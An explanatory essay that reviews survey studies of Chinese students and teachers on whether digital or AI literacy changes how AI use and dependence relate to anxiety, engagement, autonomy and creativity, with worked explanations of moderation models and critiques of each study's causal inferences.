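Psychologists have begun to test this idea, mostly with questionnaires. They have measured how people use AI, how dependent on it they feel, and their well-being, including anxiety and energy for work. These results need separate treatment because a student who finds it hard to stop using a chatbot isn't necessarily unhappy.

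### Three psychological needs

Several of these researchers start from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. Wang, Yang and Han (2026) explain in *The influence of AI literacy on pre-service teachers' learning motivation* that, in this theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to become motivated by an activity for its own sake. Autonomy means feeling that one acts by choice, competence means feeling effective, and relatedness means feeling connected with other people.

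All three are feelings, and they can be mistaken. An editor whose skill has faded without her noticing may still feel fully autonomous, although a philosopher might deny that she is. People who overrate the work they did with ChatGPT presumably feel competent. The theory's "competence" is therefore better called "felt competence", to distinguish it from digital competence, which is an ability.

AI could satisfy or frustrate each need, and Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities for university teachers in *The Double-Edged Sword Effects of Teacher–AI Collaboration on Work Engagement*. Suppose a lecturer asks a chatbot for three ways to teach a difficult topic. She has more options to choose from, finishes her preparation sooner and has more time for her students. But if her department expects her to teach from whatever the AI produces, she has less say in her course, may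 wonder whether her expertise still counts, and may interact less with her students.

Digital skill could change how working with AI affects lecturers, even if it doesn't change how much they work with it. For example, a lecturer who can tell a good lesson plan from a bad one has more reason to feel in charge of a plan she makes with AI.

### How to test whether competence changes a link

Statisticians call this moderation, a relation in which one variable changes the strength of the link between two others. The simplest model is:

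Y = b0 + b1X + b2M + b3XM

Here Y is a measure of well-being or distress, X is AI use or dependence, and M is competence. The strength of the link between X and Y is b1 + b3M, so it depends on competence unless b3 is zero. If M is the number of standard deviations above or below average, b1 is the strength of the link for a person of average competence.

If Y is an anxiety score, X is a dependence score, b1 is 3 and b3 is −1, each extra point of dependence goes with three more points of anxiety for a student of average literacy. The figure is two points for a student one standard deviation above average and four for a student one standard deviation below. Psychologists would say that literacy "buffers" the link.

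If b2 were −2 and b3 were zero, more literate students would be less anxious at every level of dependence, but greater dependence would go with the same increase in anxiety for them as for anyone else. Literate students might also feel less dependent, which would appear as a correlation between X and M, not in b2 or b3. A university needs to know b3 if it wants to protect students who already depend on AI, but that correlation is more relevant if it wants fewer students to become dependent.

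Researchers often add a step between X and Y. For example, they might propose that dependence leads students to avoid difficult feelings, and that avoidance leads to anxiety. Multiplying the coefficients for the two steps gives the strength of this indirect path, and competence could change either step. Most of the coefficients below are standardised, so a β of 0.1 means that when X is one standard deviation higher, Y tends to be a tenth of a standard deviation higher.

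### Dependence in January, anxiety in June

Liu and colleagues tested something close to this example with 1,451 students at two Chinese universities. In January 2026 the students completed the five-item scale of felt dependence and rated their own digital literacy. In March they answered questions about experiential avoidance, an unwillingness to stay in contact with unwanted thoughts and feelings. In June they completed a standard questionnaire on anxiety symptoms.

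| Link | Strength for average literacy (β) | Change per standard deviation of literacy | Plausible range of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence and later anxiety | −0.030 | 0.019 | −0.021 to 0.057 |
| Dependence and later avoidance | −0.114 | −0.021 | −0.084 to 0.040 |
| Avoidance and later anxiety | 0.677 | −0.002 | −0.046 to 0.052 |

Among students with the same level of avoidance, dependence did not predict anxiety (p = 0.147). The indirect path through avoidance was −0.077 (−0.114 × 0.677), so students who felt more dependent in January were, on the whole, slightly less anxious in June. The simple correlation between dependence and anxiety was −0.105, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in anxiety.

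This result was the opposite of what we would expect if AI use were simply harmful. Liu and colleagues checked for scoring mistakes that might have reversed it and found none. They suggest that some students with high scores may be deeply engaged in their work and use AI to check their reasoning rather than to avoid the task. They offer this as a hypothesis, which their study can't test because they didn't ask students how often they used AI or for what.

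Digital literacy changed none of the three links. The plausible ranges for its effect are narrow, which is fairly good evidence that any effect in this sample was small. Even at the most favourable end of the range, the direct link between dependence and anxiety would be only 0.021 lower for a student one standard deviation above average in literacy than for the average student.

But the study was unlikely to show a protective effect of literacy. Dependence wasn't associated with more anxiety, so there was no harm for literacy to reduce. Few students rated themselves as unskilled, either. The average literacy score was 4.08 out of 5, and a student one standard deviation below average still scored about 3.5, above the middle of the scale.

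The scale also measured broad digital literacy, such as finding, evaluating and creating digital content. A student can be excellent with spreadsheets and library databases without ever thinking to check whether a source cited by a chatbot exists. Liu and colleagues think knowledge of AI in particular might have made a difference. They also suggest that skilled students may handle AI better but feel more pressure from it because they see more of what it can do, and these effects could cancel out.

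Liu and colleagues didn't measure anxiety in January, so their three surveys show less about cause than their order suggests. If calmer students felt more dependent on AI from the start, they would probably still have been calmer in June, even if dependence had raised their anxiety a little. The strong link between avoidance and anxiety has the same problem, since a student who was already distressed in January would probably have scored high on both.

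Nearly every student completed all three surveys, which is unusual. Liu and colleagues ran the surveys during class, gave two marks of course credit for finishing, and offered other tasks to students who declined. They also matched the answers by official student number. These measures kept students in the study, but they may have made some less frank about their anxiety.

### Trouble stopping

AI literacy did weaken a link in a smaller study. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, surveyed 452 students at one Chinese university twice, four weeks apart. They studied problematic use, meaning AI use that a student has trouble controlling, such as finding it hard to stop even when she knows she should be doing something else. They treat this as a bad way of coping, not a clinical addiction.

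Kong and colleagues proposed that a student who dislikes effortful thinking feels relief when AI solves a hard problem for her, then starts using AI to avoid difficulty, and eventually has trouble stopping. They expected AI literacy to weaken the last step and academic stress to strengthen it.

The results fitted both predictions. The link between wanting to avoid difficulty and problematic use was 0.30 for an average student. Each standard deviation of AI literacy reduced it by 0.12, so it was 0.42 for students with low literacy and 0.18 for those with high literacy. Each standard deviation of stress increased it by 0.15. In this model, the link would be 0.33 for a student one standard deviation above average in both, so the extra stress would cancel out the benefit of literacy. If the model is right, a university might achieve as much by spreading out deadlines as by teaching AI literacy.

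The link among highly literate students (0.18) was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and Kong and colleagues conclude from this that high literacy neutralised the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because the p-value implies a plausible range from about zero to 0.37. The link might have vanished in these students or been as strong as in anyone else. The evidence that literacy changed the link at all is better (p = 0.021), though not strong.

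Kong and colleagues measured AI literacy, stress, the wish to avoid difficulty and problematic use all in the second survey, so the four-week gap doesn't help establish which came first in this part of the chain either. A student may rate her own judgement of AI lower because she has noticed that she can't stop using it. In that case, problematic use would have lowered her literacy score, rather than literacy protecting her from problematic use.

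Kong and colleagues' literacy questionnaire focused on critical evaluation and ethics, after they removed two items about technical operation. This might explain why they found moderation when Liu and colleagues didn't, but the two studies also measured different outcomes. Students who have trouble closing a chatbot aren't necessarily anxious, and Kong and colleagues didn't measure anxiety or any other aspect of well-being.

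### Anxiety about AI

Anxiety might also lead to dependence on AI. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* surveyed 400 students at a teacher-training university in southwest China and treated dependence as the result of anxiety, whereas Liu and colleagues treated it as the cause. The survey also covered a narrower kind of anxiety, worries about AI itself, such as having to learn it or losing jobs to it.

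Students who were more anxious about AI also felt more dependent on it, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers attribute part of this link to lower AI self-efficacy. They argue that anxious students lose confidence in their ability to steer the AI and check its output, so they hand over more of the work.

Contrary to the hypothesis that AI literacy would protect students' confidence, anxiety was more strongly linked to lower self-efficacy among students with high literacy. Each extra point of anxiety went with about 0.39 points less self-efficacy in this group, compared with 0.21 points less among students with low literacy. The indirect path from anxiety to dependence through self-efficacy was therefore stronger at high literacy (0.065) than at low literacy (0.035). The direct path from anxiety to dependence was much larger, at 0.26, and literacy didn't detectably change it.

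The researchers suggest that literate students know what good use of AI requires, such as planning prompts and verifying answers, and take their anxiety as a sign that they are falling short. This is plausible, since a student who has never heard of fabricated citations can't worry about missing one. But the researchers didn't measure the standards students set for themselves.

In the researchers' model, even among students whose anxiety was one standard deviation above average, those with high literacy scored about half a point lower on the five-point dependence scale than those with low literacy. The stronger indirect path worked in the opposite direction, but its effect was much smaller, so it doesn't show that literacy makes anxious students more dependent.

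Some of the correlation between anxiety and dependence probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. One item on the anxiety scale is about fearing that AI may make people dependent, and one on the dependence scale is about feeling uneasy without AI. A student who worries about needing AI too much could easily agree with both, even if neither anxiety nor dependence caused the other.

### Reasons for using AI

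Dependence on AI may affect people differently according to why they use it. For *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,764 students at 37 universities. They asked about four reasons for using AI: company, entertainment, escape from problems, and practical goals such as finding information. The students also rated their own creativity and AI literacy.

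Dependence was associated with each of the four reasons, but three of these associations were weaker among students who rated their literacy higher. The table shows the model's estimates of the associations for students one standard deviation below and above average in literacy.

| Reason for using AI | Link with dependence, low literacy | Link with dependence, high literacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
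| Escape | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Company | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Entertainment | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Practical goals | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The difference for practical goals could easily be due to chance. The slightly negative direct link between dependence and creativity also didn't change detectably with literacy.

The difference for escape looks large, but the scale may have produced some of it. The average escape score was 1.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, so many students were at or near the bottom. Literate students reported less use of AI for escape in general, and those who also felt little dependence couldn't score below 1. That limit alone would weaken the link between dependence and escape among literate students.

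The effects on creativity were tiny. The harmful indirect path through escape was weaker among students with high literacy (−0.013) than among those with low literacy (−0.023). The helpful path through entertainment, which went with slightly higher creativity, was also weaker among students with high literacy. All four indirect paths add up to 0.011 at low literacy and 0.006 at high literacy, so literacy made no practical difference to the total.

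Two of the paths also changed sign when the researchers added literacy to a simple model. The path through company went from negative to positive, and the path through practical goals went from positive to negative. Students who used AI for escape tended to use it for company too (a correlation of 0.79), so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Hou and colleagues advise caution about both reversals.

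These students rated their own creativity, which is different from well-being. Those who consider themselves original may also think they understand AI, and the two self-ratings had a correlation of 0.43. Both were far more weakly correlated with dependence.

### Feeling in control

Unlike these studies, Wang and colleagues measured autonomy, in a survey of 600 trainee teachers at a university in northeast China. They asked separately about four parts of AI literacy: awareness of what AI can and can't do, skill in applying it, ability to evaluate its output, and ethics. The table shows how each part correlated with the three needs. The last row covers how trainees said they used AI, including how often.

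| | Autonomy | Felt competence | Relatedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | −0.26 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Application | −0.34 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Evaluation | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Ethics | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Use of AI | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Trainees who rated themselves higher on awareness and application felt less autonomous in their studies (coefficients of −0.190 and −0.332, respectively, in the full model). Wang and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to save mental effort. Trainees who are good at using AI may therefore let it do more of their thinking and come to feel that it is directing the work.

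The last row of the table doesn't fit that explanation well. If skilled trainees felt less autonomous because they handed over more work, we would expect them to use AI more often, and heavier users to feel less autonomous. But skill in applying AI barely correlated with use (0.09), and use didn't correlate with autonomy at all. The explanation could still be right if skilled trainees hand over more work each time they use AI, which a question about frequency wouldn't detect.

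Wang and colleagues also interviewed 36 trainees and eight instructors. One trainee, from the group with the lowest combined scores for AI literacy and motivation, described asking AI for a framework at the start of every lesson plan and feeling less and less able to think independently. This sounds like the predicted loss of autonomy, but the survey found less autonomy among those who rated their AI skills highly.

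Evaluation is the part of AI literacy closest to interpretive skill. Trainees who rated themselves good at it felt more effective and more connected to others, but no more autonomous. In another interview, a trainee recalled noticing that an AI lesson plan ignored conditions in rural schools, rewriting it from experience and winning a supervisor's praise. Catching the mistake gave the trainee a sense of accomplishment, which is felt competence, but that doesn't mean the trainee felt freer to choose how to work.

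Autonomy was associated with more enjoyment of learning (0.230), so lower autonomy matters in this model. Multiplying the coefficients gives indirect effects on motivation through autonomy of about −0.04 for awareness and −0.08 for application. Wang and colleagues list these effects as positive, but the product of a negative and a positive coefficient is negative. Awareness was also associated with higher felt competence and relatedness, which would raise motivation, and its overall correlation with motivation was close to zero.

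Some of these numbers may not be stable. In a pilot survey of 304 trainees at the same university, awareness correlated at 0.54 with felt competence, compared with 0.14 in the main survey. Awareness and application correlated negatively with autonomy in both surveys, which makes that result a little more credible.

Sun and colleagues tested whether competence with AI changes how it affects people at work. They surveyed 468 university teachers in Guangdong province three times, two weeks apart. The first survey asked how far AI was involved in their work, including their decisions, and how competent they were with it. The second asked whether they had enough energy and attention for their work, and whether they felt cut off from it. The third asked how engaged they were, for example whether they felt full of energy while working.

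Teachers who worked more with AI felt more prepared for their work but also more alienated from it. Engagement was higher among teachers who felt more prepared and lower among those who felt more alienated. Overall, teachers who worked more with AI were more engaged. Among teachers who rated their competence higher, AI use was more strongly linked to feeling prepared and less strongly linked to alienation.

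This result is the most favourable to the idea that competence protects well-being. Sun and colleagues call the moderator digital competency, but they measured it with questions about choosing generative AI tools, protecting data and similar abilities, so it is closer to AI literacy and AI fluency. They attribute the result to competent teachers keeping control over their teaching, but they didn't measure autonomy. A competent teacher might instead feel readier for work because AI saved her two hours of marking.

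They also had no earlier measure of engagement, so it is uncertain whether competence raised engagement or the reverse. A teacher who already enjoyed her job may have had the energy to learn AI properly and bring it into her courses. She would still be engaged four weeks later, and it would look as though her competence had helped.

These results contradict Wang and colleagues' survey less than they seem to, because teachers who are good with AI may be more energetic at work and still feel that less of the work is their own. Researchers would have to measure autonomy and engagement in the same people to test this.

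### Do competent people feel less dependent?

The same surveys also contain evidence on a simpler question, whether people with more competence feel less need for AI.

| | Competence (self-rated) | Dependence | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Broad digital literacy | Felt dependence, 5 items | 0.06 |
| Hou and colleagues | AI literacy | Felt dependence and trouble cutting down, 5 items | −0.23 |
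| Kong and colleagues | AI literacy | Problematic use, 7 items | −0.25 |
| *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* | AI literacy | Dependence in feelings, thinking and tasks, 22 items | −0.53 |

In all three surveys that measured AI literacy, students with more of it felt less dependent on AI. Students with more general digital literacy felt very slightly more dependent. This fits the earlier finding on medical AI, which people with more digital literacy tended to trust more and people with more AI literacy tended to trust less.

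The size of the link varies widely, and the choice of literacy questionnaire doesn't explain why. Hou and colleagues used the same one as the researchers on AI anxiety, minus three of its 12 items. Differences between the dependence questionnaires may explain more. A student who sees herself as a critical user will want to deny the habits on the 22-item scale, such as asking AI for answers before thinking.

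If these correlations reflect a real effect of literacy, they are evidence that competence changes how much people depend on AI. But they are based on self-reports. In the flood budget experiment, people with more AI literacy thought less of the assistant but followed it more often. Similarly, a student could say she doesn't need AI and still accept nearly everything it tells her.

### Use, dependence or well-being?

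Five of the studies tested whether competence changes a link, but in only two of them was the final outcome a form of well-being.

| | Link tested | Final outcome | With more competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Dependence and later anxiety | Well-being | No change |
| Sun and colleagues | Working with AI and later engagement | Well-being at work | Helpful path stronger, harmful path weaker |
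| Kong and colleagues | Avoiding difficulty and trouble stopping | Use | Weaker |
| *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* | Anxiety about AI and dependence | Dependence | Direct path unchanged, indirect path stronger |
| Hou and colleagues | Dependence and creativity | Self-rated creativity | Direct path unchanged, some indirect paths weaker |

The two studies of well-being have conflicting results, and they differ in too many ways for us to say why. Sun and colleagues asked about competence with AI, while Liu and colleagues asked about digital skills in general. One study was about working with AI, and the other was about feeling insecure without it. The teachers in one study had established careers and may feel less threatened by AI than the first-year students in the other.

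All of these surveys, including the one of trainee teachers, took place in China, and most covered students at one or two universities. Liu and colleagues included only students who had used AI, and Kong and colleagues' participants all used it at least once a week. Both samples would therefore include few or no students who had given up AI because it made them anxious, which could make AI look less harmful than it is.

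All the answers were self-reported, so some of the correlations may come from how people tend to answer questionnaires. People who tend to agree with statements will score higher on any two questionnaires that mostly ask for agreement, and people who want to look capable will claim more literacy and less dependence. Most of the researchers checked for this bias by testing whether a single factor accounted for most of the variation in the answers. It never did, but the test would miss a smaller bias. Kong and colleagues consider the test too insensitive and used a stricter one, while Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the bias.

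A tendency to agree with survey statements is less likely to make literacy look like a moderator, because it raises scores similarly at every level of literacy. Floor and ceiling effects are a bigger concern, as with the students who already had the lowest possible score for using AI to escape.

The direction of cause is the hardest problem. An anxious student may turn to a chatbot for reassurance, or a student who relies on a chatbot may grow anxious about what she could do without it. A heavy course load could cause both the anxiety and the dependence. If every survey measured dependence, anxiety and literacy, researchers could see whether dependence rises before anxiety or after it.

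An experiment would be better still. Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 400 students to take a course in AI literacy, then randomly assign half of each group to do a month's coursework with AI and the rest to do it without. Let X be 1 for students who use AI and M be 1 for those who took the course. If using AI raises anxiety by two points among untaught students and by one point among taught students, b1 is 2 and b3 is −1, and the course has halved the harm. If it raises anxiety by two points in both groups, b3 is zero and the course has not reduced the harm, even if its students say they learned a lot. The experiment would test only the effects of using AI, though, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel dependent on it.
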